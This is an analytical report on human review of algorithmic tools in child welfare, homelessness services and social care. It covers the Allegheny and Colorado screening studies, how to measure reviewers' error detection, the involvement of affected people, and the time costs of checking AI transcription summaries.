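Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A screener listens to the caller and decides whether to send an investigator to the family ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). She can look up hundreds of pieces of data about the people involved, more than anyone can weigh systematically for every call. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these records into a single score.

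*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool works. Developers trained two statistical models on the county's referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. For each child in a new referral, one model estimates the probability of a placement outside the home, and the other estimates the probability of another call about the child. Both models use demographic data and records of child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone associated with the referral. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener only the highest score across both models and all the children.

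Suppose a call concerns three children. Their scores for foster care placement are 5, 8 and 6, and their scores for another call are 12, 17 and 11. The screener sees only the highest score, 17. She cannot tell from it which child it belongs to, or that it reflects the chance of another call rather than of foster care. Another call might mean that the child is in danger or that the family has a hostile neighbour.

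If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the referral a "mandatory screen-in". The label is misleading, because the screener can still close the case if a supervisor approves.

### What screeners did when the scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had miscalculated some scores. Certain database queries had returned zero instead of the real values, so part of a family's history might not count. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were too low and others too high. The county was open about the fault, which allowed De-Arteaga and her colleagues to study errors that no one could ethically introduce as an experiment. They compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen, in 27,575 child records from 11,802 referrals. They left out cases in which the screener had no choice, such as allegations of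 sexual abuse, which the county must investigate.

The screeners used both the tool's scores and their own judgement. They screened in about 45 per cent of cases both before and after its launch, but afterwards they chose more of the families with the highest scores and fewer with low or moderate ones. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. The investigations supported their judgement. After a visit, the county opened a case for more than half of the families in this band whose scores were too low, but for only 15 per cent of the others.

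Screeners were much worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the very top of the scale, they treated families with inflated scores much like families whose scores were correct. They screened in 66 per cent of all referrals that the tool labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake, so more than half of the mislabelled families were still investigated. Some of these investigations may have been justified by what the caller said, whatever the score.

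The screener's position helps explain the difference between the two kinds of error. A caller's description of a frightened child with bruises gives her a reason to act despite a low score. If the score is high and the call is unremarkable, she may suppose that the score reflects something in the records that she has not read. She also has more to fear from an inquiry into a child she left in danger than from a complaint by a family who did not need a visit. But officials can also err towards leniency. De-Arteaga and her colleagues cite a study of mistakes in sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were too harsh.

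The study may make the screeners look better than they were, because the researchers recalculated the scores later, after some records had changed for ordinary reasons, such as officials identifying a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation led to such a change, the "correct" score would partly reflect the screener's own decision to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider these changes less likely than the faulty zeros to have significantly affected scores.

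### The racial gap, and a correction to it

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues asked in 2022 what would have happened if Allegheny had let the tool decide alone. They found that it would have screened in 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Screeners using the tool had produced a gap of 9 points. The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

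| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The hypothetical policy would have sent investigators to many more families of both races, and a higher overall rate can by itself widen a gap in percentage points. But the ratio between the two groups' rates would also have risen. Under the tool alone, Black children would have been 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated, compared with 1.16 times under the screeners.

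A more serious qualification is that the gap was already 7.8 points before the county had any tool, as the first row of the table shows. The screeners kept the tool from widening that gap but barely reduced it. A smaller gap also does not prove that the right families were investigated, because that depends on which children were actually at risk.

The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0 per cent of children and the screeners for 46.5 per cent. In the new analysis, the tool was correct for 48.4 per cent and the screeners for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it judges screeners by how well they predict the tool's target outcomes, while screeners have a different idea of what they are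 trying to get right.

These findings all concern decisions screeners made between 2015 and 2018. Two roughly before-and-after evaluations, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) and Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024), found that racial disparities in child protection fell when staff had algorithmic support. The effects on children's welfare were less clear.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a stronger test, a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there meet on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. The tool estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years, again as a score from 1 to 20. From November 2020 to March 2022, it showed the scores for a random selection of households and withheld the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams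 did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could.

Grimon and Mills judged the results by hospital records, which the child protection agency does not control. Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. This estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also improved, and that result just passes the threshold.

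The teams achieved this without investigating more families. They chose better among families with similar scores, but did not become more likely to investigate families with high scores. Their notes suggest that they did this by paying more attention, when the score was available, to things it left out, such as family structure and recent changes in circumstances. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

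The trial could not legally or practically include a group of families for whom the tool decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated that outcome statistically. They concluded that teams with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done by itself. Their evidence on race is limited. Teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children when they did not have the score, and this difference largely disappeared when they did. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

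The study is also part of a research programme whose leaders include the tool's main developer, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable. Even so, it is the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce, and it supported combining staff and algorithm. It does not refute his general finding that human review usually fails, because the Colorado county had arranged review unusually well. The teams had independent evidence, full authority and colleagues to argue with, and they knew what information the score was based on.

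### What the staff knew

The most obvious information that staff had and both tools lacked was what the caller had just said. Colorado law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history with the agency and therefore a low score. A family with a long history may have a score of 20, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation does not describe abuse or neglect.

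In Allegheny, screeners could also open the records behind the score. When the tool wrongly counted a family's history as zero, the correct history was still in the database. A screener who saw only the score could not have noticed the fault. This is a practical argument against software that replaces the file with a number or a summary, however much time it saves.

The third thing was experience. De-Arteaga and her colleagues point out that Allegheny's screeners had learned to read raw records before the tool existed, and they ask whether people who start the job later will do as well. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) argues that long use of AI can also erode people's expertise without their noticing until they need it. If this happens, an evaluation from a tool's first two years will overstate how well staff can check it in its tenth year. An agency could guard against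 this by having new screeners assess some cases without a score, and by repeating the evaluation as experienced staff leave.

Staff also weigh things that predictions don't cover. A risk score estimates how likely something is to happen to a child, but a screener has to decide whether a visit would help, and it may not help even when the score is high. Of the Colorado children with the highest scores, 30 per cent had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another investigation might add little.

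### When discretion adds bias

Discretion lets staff correct a tool, but it also lets them apply their own prejudices. The clearest evidence comes from American courts, where judges in several places see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Green reports that judges often override recommendations for release. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. As a result, introducing the scores has sometimes widened racial disparities in detention.

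De-Arteaga and her colleagues describe a study in which judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, which widened the gap between counties. Within counties, judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. This is what selective adherence would look like, since the judges accepted reassuring advice less readily when it was about Black defendants. The figures alone cannot prove that stereotypes were the reason, because the judges knew things about each defendant that the score did not include.

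In Allegheny, by contrast, De-Arteaga and her colleagues found no sign that screeners' willingness to follow the tool depended on a family's race or the poverty of its neighbourhood in a way that would compound existing injustice. It is unclear why screeners and judges differed. An Allegheny screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the highest-scoring cases, and the Colorado teams had to decide unanimously, whereas a judge usually decides alone. But the locations, decisions and tools also differed.

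The judges had evidence, competence and authority, and nobody could easily punish them for disagreeing with a score. Meeting the conditions for a meaningful review therefore doesn't guarantee a fair one. To find out whether its reviewers are fair, an agency has to compare their overrides across groups of people. This makes the staff, as well as the tool, subject to system review.

### Why the override rate misleads

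Green notes that official guidance in Europe and the UK treats very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that the decision is really automated. It is a natural suspicion, but the override rate cannot confirm it. Suppose three teams each review 1,000 AI-generated summaries:

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an error | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Summaries the team changed | 30 | 10 | 10 |
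| Override rate | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Errors among the changed summaries | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Share of errors caught | 40% | 90% | 18% |
| Errors that remain | 30 | 1 | 41 |

Team A misses 30 errors, even though its override rate, the highest of the three, might make it look the most conscientious. Team B has a better tool, catches nearly all of the tool's errors and misses only one. Team C has the same override rate as Team B but misses 41. Team A also changed ten correct summaries, and Team B changed one. If each of those changes introduced a mistake, Team A's total would rise to 40 and Team B's to two.

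A target for the number of changes would make things worse. If the council told every team to change at least 3 per cent of summaries, Team B would have to change 20 more, and at most one of them would contain an error.

Managers need to know the share of errors that each team catches, and they can only measure this if they know where some of the errors are. A manager could, for example, add 20 summaries with known mistakes to each team's queue and remove them before they reach anyone's record. Team A would catch about eight, Team B about 18 and Team C three or four. Managers could also use the results to estimate how many errors the tool makes. Team A found 20 real errors, so if it catches 40 per cent of them, there were about 50 in total.

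Twenty planted errors are enough to tell Team A from Team B, but too few to rank teams of similar quality. Team A caught eight of the 20, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 61 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Staff will notice a wrong date of birth more easily than a missing sentence about a daughter who carries the shopping, so a test of wrong dates would overstate how many errors they catch. Staff should know that the test exists and is meant to improve the review, or they may reasonably see it as a trap.

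The other way is a second reading, in which a colleague checks 200 randomly chosen approved summaries against the recordings without knowing what the first reviewer did. She should find about six errors in Team A's sample, eight in Team C's and probably none in Team B's. The great advantage of this method over planting is that it uses real errors. But it takes longer, the council has to keep recordings for a while, and the result depends on the second reader being good at the job. If she also catches only 40 per cent of errors, she will find two or three of Team A's six, and the team will look much safer than it is.

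Neither method works as well for risk scores, because a prediction about one family is rarely simply right or wrong. A manager can plant a miscalculated score to see whether staff notice it, which is more or less what happened by accident with Allegheny's faulty database. She can't plant a wrong prediction in the same way, because she doesn't know what will happen to the child.

### When agencies undervalue what staff know

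These tests depend on managers believing that staff have something to contribute. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, describe research on workplace AI in jobs done mostly by women, including a 2026 article by Kawakami and colleagues on "AI failure loops in devalued work". According to its title, these loops result from too much confidence in AI combined with too little in workers' expertise. In Pandey and Saxena's summary, undervaluing frontline staff creates a self-reinforcing loop through the design, evaluation and deployment of tools.

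Such a loop could develop in a council's social care department. Managers who regard assessments as form-filling buy a tool that fills in forms. They evaluate it by the minutes it saves, so they do not record what social workers had to add or correct. The tool looks successful, so the council concludes that the work needed less skill than social workers claimed and involves them even less in choosing the next tool. When that tool fails, the council sees the failure as another reason to automate, or to blame whoever approved the draft.

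Councils may also be unaware of some AI outputs. A manager can hardly organise a second reading of AI summaries if she believes that her staff wrote them unaided. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who make policy for, manage or use AI in British public services. Several said that council staff use ChatGPT secretly or unsafely, sometimes with sensitive case notes, and one reported that more than a thousand users a month visited it at one council. The interviewees also said that the workforce was not ready for AI and that there were gaps in human accountability.

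### Errors that a good reviewer cannot see

Even skilled, unhurried reviewers with the full file and managers who welcome disagreement will miss errors that do not show in any single case, such as a tool describing women's needs more mildly than men's. They will also miss errors they share with the tool. If a council's staff have recorded missed appointments as a sign of neglect, a model trained on those records will score them that way, and a social worker who learned the job from those staff may judge them the same way. Her agreement with the score will then feel like independent confirmation, although both rest on the same assumption.

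Other errors never reach a reviewer. A screener can reconsider a low score while the caller is on the line, but once she has closed the case, it may go unreviewed unless someone calls again. In the Colorado county, families often do not learn that anyone reported them, so they cannot object to anything in the file.

Frontline staff can also miss facts that nobody has recorded. Allegheny's screeners could correct the faulty scores because the true history was in the database or the caller mentioned it. But the records could not show that a mother had missed three appointments because the clinic had moved and she could no longer get there by bus. To learn this, a screener would have to ask her or someone who knows her.

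## What affected people can see, and who speaks for them

A mother who missed three clinic appointments could quickly explain why, but her file contains only the dates. Many affected people know things like this that an agency will usually learn only by asking them. Asking is hard because many of them fear the agency or have never heard of the tool, and some are small children.

### What the person described knows

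AI outputs can contain false statements. CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a 2026 webinar on children's care in Scotland, describes a case from the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews with social workers. A tool wrote that someone showed signs of suicidal ideation, although nobody had mentioned this in the conversation. The social worker checked the draft and removed the passage. If it had stayed in, a colleague who read the file later would have had no reason to doubt it. These tools delete the original audio within 30 days as standard, according to Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, and after that a family court might have only the person's own account to weigh against the file.

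Other records are accurate but leave out what matters. Some of the social workers' AI drafts mentioned the weather or a family's pets but left out the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing their child. Records also go out of date. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, spoke to a woman who had once needed housing because she had grown up in foster care and had no family to help her. When they met her, she was likely to become homeless again, this time because she was ill and could not work. She had phoned the county to update her information, but nobody answered.

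The hardest errors to see come from proxies, which a system measures because it cannot measure what really matters. The county in Kuo and colleagues' study wants to house the people most at risk on the street, but enough homes become vacant for fewer than half of those who need one. Its algorithm uses administrative records to predict three outcomes for a person who stays homeless for another year: more than four emergency room visits, a publicly funded stay in a mental health hospital, and time in jail. It combines these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, and people with higher scores join the waiting lists for more support.

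One man went to hospital in so much pain that he could hardly move. Staff searched him three times, apparently for drugs, and he left. If he now avoids hospitals, he will have fewer visits on record and may get a lower score, although he is no safer. County workers had noticed the same problem. One described a person who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops because he has moved into a tent, though his health is probably worse than before.

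Proxies in child protection can make poverty, or a request for help, look like a sign of danger. Washington (2025), in *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, interviewed 13 Black parents whom New York City's child welfare agency had investigated. One went to a police station three months after giving birth to report that her child's father had assaulted her. An officer reported this to the child abuse hotline, and caseworkers came to her door that night. They found no maltreatment but referred her to support services, which she accepted in the hope of meeting other new mothers. One of the agency's models counts how often a family has enrolled in therapy programmes, but this count cannot distinguish a mother in crisis from one who wanted company. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) likewise found that easily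 counted risk factors give an incomplete and biased picture of families.

As the county worker's example shows, people other than those affected can also spot a bad proxy. Affected people can add the reason behind their own record. Finding out whether that reason is common requires asking many people.

### Correcting a record, contesting a decision and judging the system

Suppose the man who avoids hospitals gets a housing score of 3. He could correct his record, for example by adding an illness that a free clinic treated but did not report to the county. He could contest the decision by asking a county worker to score him again with a questionnaire that the county reserves for cases where the algorithm's score seems wrong. Or he could join others in judging the system and ask whether hospital visits are a sensible measure of danger.

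To correct his record, an applicant has to see it while the county can still change it. To contest the decision, he needs to know that a tool influenced it and have access to an official who can overrule the tool. To judge the system, he needs information about how the tool works and how it has treated many other people, which the county would not normally give to one applicant.

A right of appeal leaves most of the system unchanged, though public bodies often offer it as the answer to all three needs. Suppose the county has 100 homes for 250 people, and the algorithm scores 40 of those people too low because they avoid hospitals. If five of the 40 appeal and win, the other 35 still have the wrong score. Because there are no extra homes, five people who would have had one now go without. The five who win are also likely to be the most confident of the 40, who may not be the most vulnerable.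 One participant in Kuo and colleagues' study had got in through the questionnaire and put this down to being "a really good test taker".

People cannot appeal against a tool they do not know about. Only two of Washington's 13 parents knew that the agency used algorithms. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that many people do not know about the screening tool there either. Those who do appeal usually have to show that the agency got their case wrong under its own rules. If the agency has calculated the man's score correctly, his appeal may fail even though the formula is poor.

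Some individual cases change a whole system. The SCHUFA judgment began with one person's refused loan and now affects scoring across the EU. An agency could also record why appeals succeed and look for patterns. But a landmark case needs a lawyer and takes years, and a log of appeals leaves out people who never appealed. A group that judges the system can't replace the appeal, because the man needs somewhere to live this winter and the group might only persuade the county to drop a bad proxy next year.

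### What affected people told researchers

For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held some of the first workshops on this subject, with 83 people in the United States, including families with experience of child protection, agency employees and service providers. Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from a general distrust of the existing system. They also disliked decisions that centred on families' deficits, according to *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022). Brown and her colleagues suggested making people more comfortable through greater transparency and better communication.

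Transparency can also frighten people. In *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, a set of slides by one of the team, Chouldechova (2020) reports that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they thought that telling a mother that women like her had a one in five chance of losing their child would come across as a threat, and they were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical tool. A visitor should probably not bring up that figure when first meeting a new mother, but a group of mothers judging the tool would need it.

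It is natural to recommend better communication if the tool is going to stay. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* that Brown's team worked with a child protection agency and asked about particular design choices. Stapleton, who also led the reanalysis of Allegheny's screening data, worked independently of any agency and asked whether such tools should exist. His team ran seven online workshops for 35 people, mostly parents who had been through the system and people who worked in it, two groups that overlapped a good deal. In each workshop, participants spent ten minutes learning how predictive models work, an hour in discussion and 20 minutes proposing changes.

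Of the 32 people who answered a survey question on whether current models would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed, five agreed and eight were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. These figures do not measure what parents in general think, because the team found participants through its own contacts and an organisation for affected parents. The workshops hardly changed anyone's opinion.

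The participants suggested many alternatives to rejecting the tools. Many wanted to use the data to evaluate the agencies. One argued that if a family has had six cases, the agency has failed to help six times, so the number measures the agency and not the parents. Two suggested a tool that would tell teachers and others with a legal duty to report suspected abuse when not to make a report. Others suggested using predictions to decide who gets help first, though some feared that this would only bring more families under surveillance.

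Kuo and colleagues tested the objection that people without technical knowledge have little to contribute. A county worker told them it was worth asking the public about the housing programme but not about the algorithm. The researchers turned the county's long technical reports into eight comic strips, on subjects such as the algorithm's purpose, its data and its predictions. Each strip had a blank panel, and participants said what they would put there before seeing what the developers had done. Twelve people who were or had been homeless, four county workers and five staff of non-profit organisations took part. Sessions lasted 108 minutes on average, and each participant received $60.

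A formerly homeless man thought the county had chosen to predict the problems people cause for others rather than the problems they suffer themselves. A service provider made a similar point about the predicted outcomes, all of which cost public bodies money. A county worker observed that the training data came from a time when homeless people had to phone for help, but staff now went out to find them, so the people they met might be more vulnerable than those in the data. Making these criticisms required a clear explanation of what the algorithm predicts and from what data, but no mathematics.

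Finding out how much such flaws matter requires an analyst. One provider guessed that a 25-year-old woman new to the streets would score "a zero or one", though the scale starts at 1. The county could check how many people like her the algorithm ranks too low. Even if affected people lack technical knowledge, that is no reason to rely on staff alone. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) found that child welfare caseworkers lacked an adequate understanding of the algorithms they used.

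The county had a decent reason for introducing the algorithm. The old questionnaire asked people whether they had exchanged sex for money or run drugs for someone, and officials worried that answering forced people to relive traumatic experiences. But providers could discuss the questions with the county at least once a year and suggest new ones, an advantage the algorithm lacks.

These three studies mainly report what people said in discussion. Meers and colleagues ran an experiment on automated notes with 1,127 carers in England, of whom 1,102 passed an attention check. Each carer read one of three versions, assigned at random, of a story about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during a care assessment. In the first, the social worker typed the notes. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary, which the social worker checked and corrected where necessary. In the third,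 the social worker used the AI summary without checking it. The carers then rated the process on nine measures of fairness. For five of these measures, the table shows the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| The process... | Social worker's notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
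| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| treated Alex as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| gave Alex sufficient control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

Participants rated the checked AI summary about as highly as the social worker's own notes on six of the nine measures, with no statistically significant difference. They rated it lower on privacy, on treating Alex as a person and on collecting only the necessary information. They rated the unchecked summary much lower on almost every measure.

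This is strong evidence that carers want a human check, but it cannot show that the check works. In the story, the social worker had reviewed and corrected the summary, and participants could not see whether she had missed anything. A council with a nominal review could describe it in the same words and would probably earn the same trust, which is the false reassurance Green warned about.

Many participants who broadly accepted the tools wrote in their comments that the person assessed should receive the summary and be able to correct it. The woman whose daughter drives her to the shops could then have found the missing sentence before the manager set her hours.

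### Who counts as affected

Affected people are those whom an output describes or whose treatment it influences. The woman with too few hours of care and the daughter who looks after her are clearly affected people. The definition needs to be applied more carefully to people who cannot take part or whom nobody has noticed.

A tool that scores families affects their children, yet Stapleton and colleagues excluded under-18s and recruited only one former foster child and one adoptee. Parents can't always speak for their children. A violent parent may welcome a score that is too low, even though it may leave the child in danger. Older children can say some things for themselves. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that some children disliked having a recording device in the room because it reminded them of police interviews, and a council could ask children about this directly. It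 could also ask adults who grew up in care, since some return to read their files. According to the CELCIS transcript, a few councils have involved people with experience of care when evaluating transcription tools, but many had too little money to evaluate them in such depth.

People in crisis fall within the definition, but they may be unable to review anything. Some of Washington's parents signed forms releasing their medical records in an emergency room or in a hospital bed after giving birth. Others may be too ill to recognise how vulnerable they are. An agency can ask people again once the crisis has passed. In Kuo and colleagues' study, seven of the 12 people with experience of homelessness were no longer homeless. They had less to lose by speaking, but they were also the ones who had found a way out of homelessness. A medical worker in the same study was most worried about people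 who eat from dustbins and never go into hospital, and who are unlikely to take part in a 108-minute interview.

A person whom a tool wrongly fails to flag is also affected, because "influences" has to include missing out on help that the person would otherwise have received. Otherwise the definition would cover a family that gets an unnecessary visit but not a child who needed a visit and didn't get one. The medical worker advised worrying about "who's not in the waiting room", but these people are hard to find because nothing happened to them. An agency has to look where it has little data of its own, such as in free clinics and street outreach, and compare the people it meets there with those the tool selects.

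Almost anyone might claim a benefit or need care one day, so a definition of affected people that includes future claimants would exclude almost nobody. It seems better to say that future claimants are not yet affected by a tool but have an interest in it. Someone should represent that interest, because a tool that a council buys this year may still be in use when they apply.

The definition also includes people who benefit. In *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) reports that several parents said the agency's flag had moved them up the queue for public housing. A panel made up only of people harmed by a tool would not hear from these parents.

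### Who can speak for them

Most affected people will never sit on a panel, so somebody has to speak for the rest. The usual candidates know different things:

| Reviewers | What they can speak to | What they cannot speak to |
|---|---|---|
| Service users | Why their records look as they do, and how the service treats them | How common their experience is, and people whom the service never reached |
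| Advocates | Problems that recur in many families, and criticism that users are afraid to make | People who never contact an advocate or who disagree with the organisation |
| Professionals | How staff use the output, and what happens afterwards | What people hide from the service |
| Randomly chosen residents | How to share limited help fairly, and the interests of future claimants | What it is like to be scored or investigated |

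Professionals are the easiest to consult, so agencies may be tempted to let them speak for everyone. In the webinar, Stephen Morgan, who directs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, said that the families his service talks to are encouraged by its transcription tool and that very few people have expressed serious concern. He may be right, but parents who depend on a social worker have good reason to avoid criticising the tools that worker uses. A parent in Stapleton and colleagues' study also said that communities hide their struggles instead of asking for help.

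Carers can also be poor substitutes for the people they care for. A daughter may want more hours of home care so that she can keep her job, while her mother may prefer fewer strangers in the house. In the English experiment, about half of the participants cared for someone who had been through a care assessment, but only 10 per cent had been through one themselves.

Advocates who have been through the system come closest to combining personal experience with a wider view. Many of the parents in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops were such advocates. They are likely to be more critical than other parents, because people rarely become advocates after a good experience. None of the four studies used randomly chosen residents, so the argument for including them rests on reasoning rather than on evidence from those studies. These residents have no stake in a particular case, and any of them might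 need the service later. But they may share the public's prejudices about homeless people or parents under investigation, so they need to hear from affected people before they judge anything.

Service users may fear losing help if they criticise the people who provide it. One of Washington's parents refused to release her medical records and said that the agency retaliated by stopping her visits with her children. Researchers have found ways to reduce this fear. Kuo and colleagues met each participant separately and passed anonymous comments between homeless people and county workers. Their comic strips also had a fictional main character, so that participants could discuss a delicate subject without talking about themselves. Stapleton and colleagues ran two workshops for parents only. Even so, one participant suspected that the tools' inventors were behind the study and were using it to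 prepare answers to their critics. An agency that runs its own review should expect more suspicion, and would do well to let an outside body choose the participants and hold their names.

Affected people also disagree with each other. The housing algorithm does not use race, and one service provider asked how anyone could call it equitable when Black people face discrimination every day. An African American homeless participant thought race should not matter, because anything can happen to anyone. A survey could not settle this by averaging the answers. But the disagreement shows that leaving race out was a choice about fairness, which the developers made without asking either of them.

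Some people will reject the tool altogether. Several homeless participants objected to ranking people for housing at all because they believed everyone has a right to a home, and some of Stapleton and colleagues' participants wanted to abolish the child protection system. People with these views may be unable to help an agency improve a tool when the task is to check summaries, but they can contribute to a design review, where one possible answer is not to build the tool. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised and blocked an algorithm for predicting which children might end up in the juvenile justice system.

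Affected people could still be wrong about a particular tool. The Colorado trial found fewer injury-related hospital admissions among children whose cases were discussed with a score available, and parents who have suffered from an investigation may give this finding too little weight. A panel on a child protection tool should see such evidence and include adults who needed protection as children and did not get it.

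## What review costs in time, training and pay

Panels of affected people and everyday checks of draft summaries both take staff time and money. Many councils buy AI tools because they are short of both. If a council tells its social workers to check every draft but gives them no time for it, some will do the checks in the evening and others will barely do them.

### Errors and checks in 17 local authorities

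The Ada Lovelace Institute's study of transcription tools, *Scribe and prejudice?*, is the main source on how this works in practice. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, mostly with social workers. They also spoke to senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools.

The researchers heard about many errors, of which the invented suicidal ideation was probably the most serious. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one social worker had seen wrong names, and talk about somebody's cat, in a child's file because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly. Another often got "gibberish". A third found her tool's language about children in her care "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. A reader can spot an irrelevant remark about a cat in seconds. But if the tool has misheard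 a strong accent, the sentence may look normal, and the social worker has to remember the conversation or go back to the recording to check it.

Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, said in the CELCIS webinar that some social workers went through each draft line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the council's system. CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care that published a detailed summary of the study, puts the careful checks at about an hour. None of the people interviewed thought that errors were slipping through their own checks, but some had seen errors in their colleagues' records, so at least a few were probably too confident.

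The sample is too small to show how common such errors are, and councils' own evaluations don't help much because they mostly count hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and people on waiting lists. Managers told the researchers that they were under pressure to show a return on investment. One social worker said that her team was usually asked how much time the tool had saved, "rather than a quality aspect". An evaluation that counts the time a tool saves on writing but omits the time staff spend checking its output will overstate the benefit. Beam, which makes the widely used tool Magic Notes, commissioned research in which practitioners reported spending less time on recording and assessments. But Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* notes that they also had to make edits, which were sometimes time-consuming.

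Social workers accept responsibility for the final record, and the institute warns that they could face professional or legal repercussions for the tool's errors. A social worker whose caseload leaves her two minutes for each check therefore bears a risk that her manager created. Participants in Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* debated whether prescriptive guidance from the profession's regulator might contradict the principle that social workers are accountable. A rule on how much time employers must allow for checking would avoid this problem, because the social worker would still be accountable for how she used that time.

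### What training costs

CASCAIDr describes the social workers in Britain as exhausted and under-trained in AI. Many American social workers surveyed by the Moritz Center (2026) also reported insufficient training, and were unsure which uses of AI were appropriate.

Stephen Morgan, director of social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council in south-west Scotland, made training compulsory, and the council trained 1,100 staff. He let them choose whether to use the tool, and about 300 now use it regularly. If the training took three hours per person (an illustrative figure), it took 3,300 staff hours in total, or 11 for each regular user. Staff in the council's pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average, so a regular user who saved about that much would make up the 11 hours in under two weeks.

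Training therefore takes less time than checking, which staff have to repeat for every draft. Training alone is also less effective, because automation bias persists after it. The institute recommends teaching staff about the tools' specific risks, such as invented content and biased language, instead of general digital skills. It also wants managers to attend, which makes sense because they decide how much time other staff have.

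### A time budget for checking

Suppose a social worker produces 20 summaries a week and the tool saves her 60 minutes of writing on each. She then saves 1,200 minutes a week, before counting the time she spends checking the summaries.

| Checking time per summary | Checking time per week | Saving that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 40 minutes | 1,160 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 200 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
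| 30 minutes | 600 minutes | 600 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 1,200 minutes | None |

Even with 30 minutes of checking per summary, she saves ten hours. The reported saving in Swindon's pilot was larger, at 150 minutes per assessment write-up. A 30-minute check would use up a fifth of that, compared with half in the example above, unless the shorter write-up time already included a proper check.

So the tool can save enough time for careful checks, provided managers don't use that time for something else. Suppose each extra case takes two hours, apart from checking the summary. Ten extra cases would use all 1,200 minutes, leaving the social worker with 30 summaries and no time to check them. With nine extra cases, she would have about four minutes for each summary. If her manager set aside 30 minutes for every check, she could take only four extra cases. Checking every summary carefully therefore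 means she sees six fewer people a week than she could with no checking.

Some managers have already started to fill the time the tool saves with more work. Bruff said that junior managers in some councils set a minimum number of people for social workers to see each week. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. At a council that had adopted the tool to reduce its backlog, staff got through many more cases but still worked long hours and were disappointed with the quality of their conversations. At another, which had adopted it to improve work-life balance, staff were enthusiastic about logging off at five.

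Morgan told his staff at the start that he would not use the tool to cut costs, because they were already too busy. Before the council had the tool, it found that staff in children's services worked nine unpaid hours a week. The pilot, in a different team, saved up to nine hours a week. If the savings are similar in children's services, the tool may do little more than end the unpaid overtime. If managers filled those nine hours with other work, staff would still be working unpaid.

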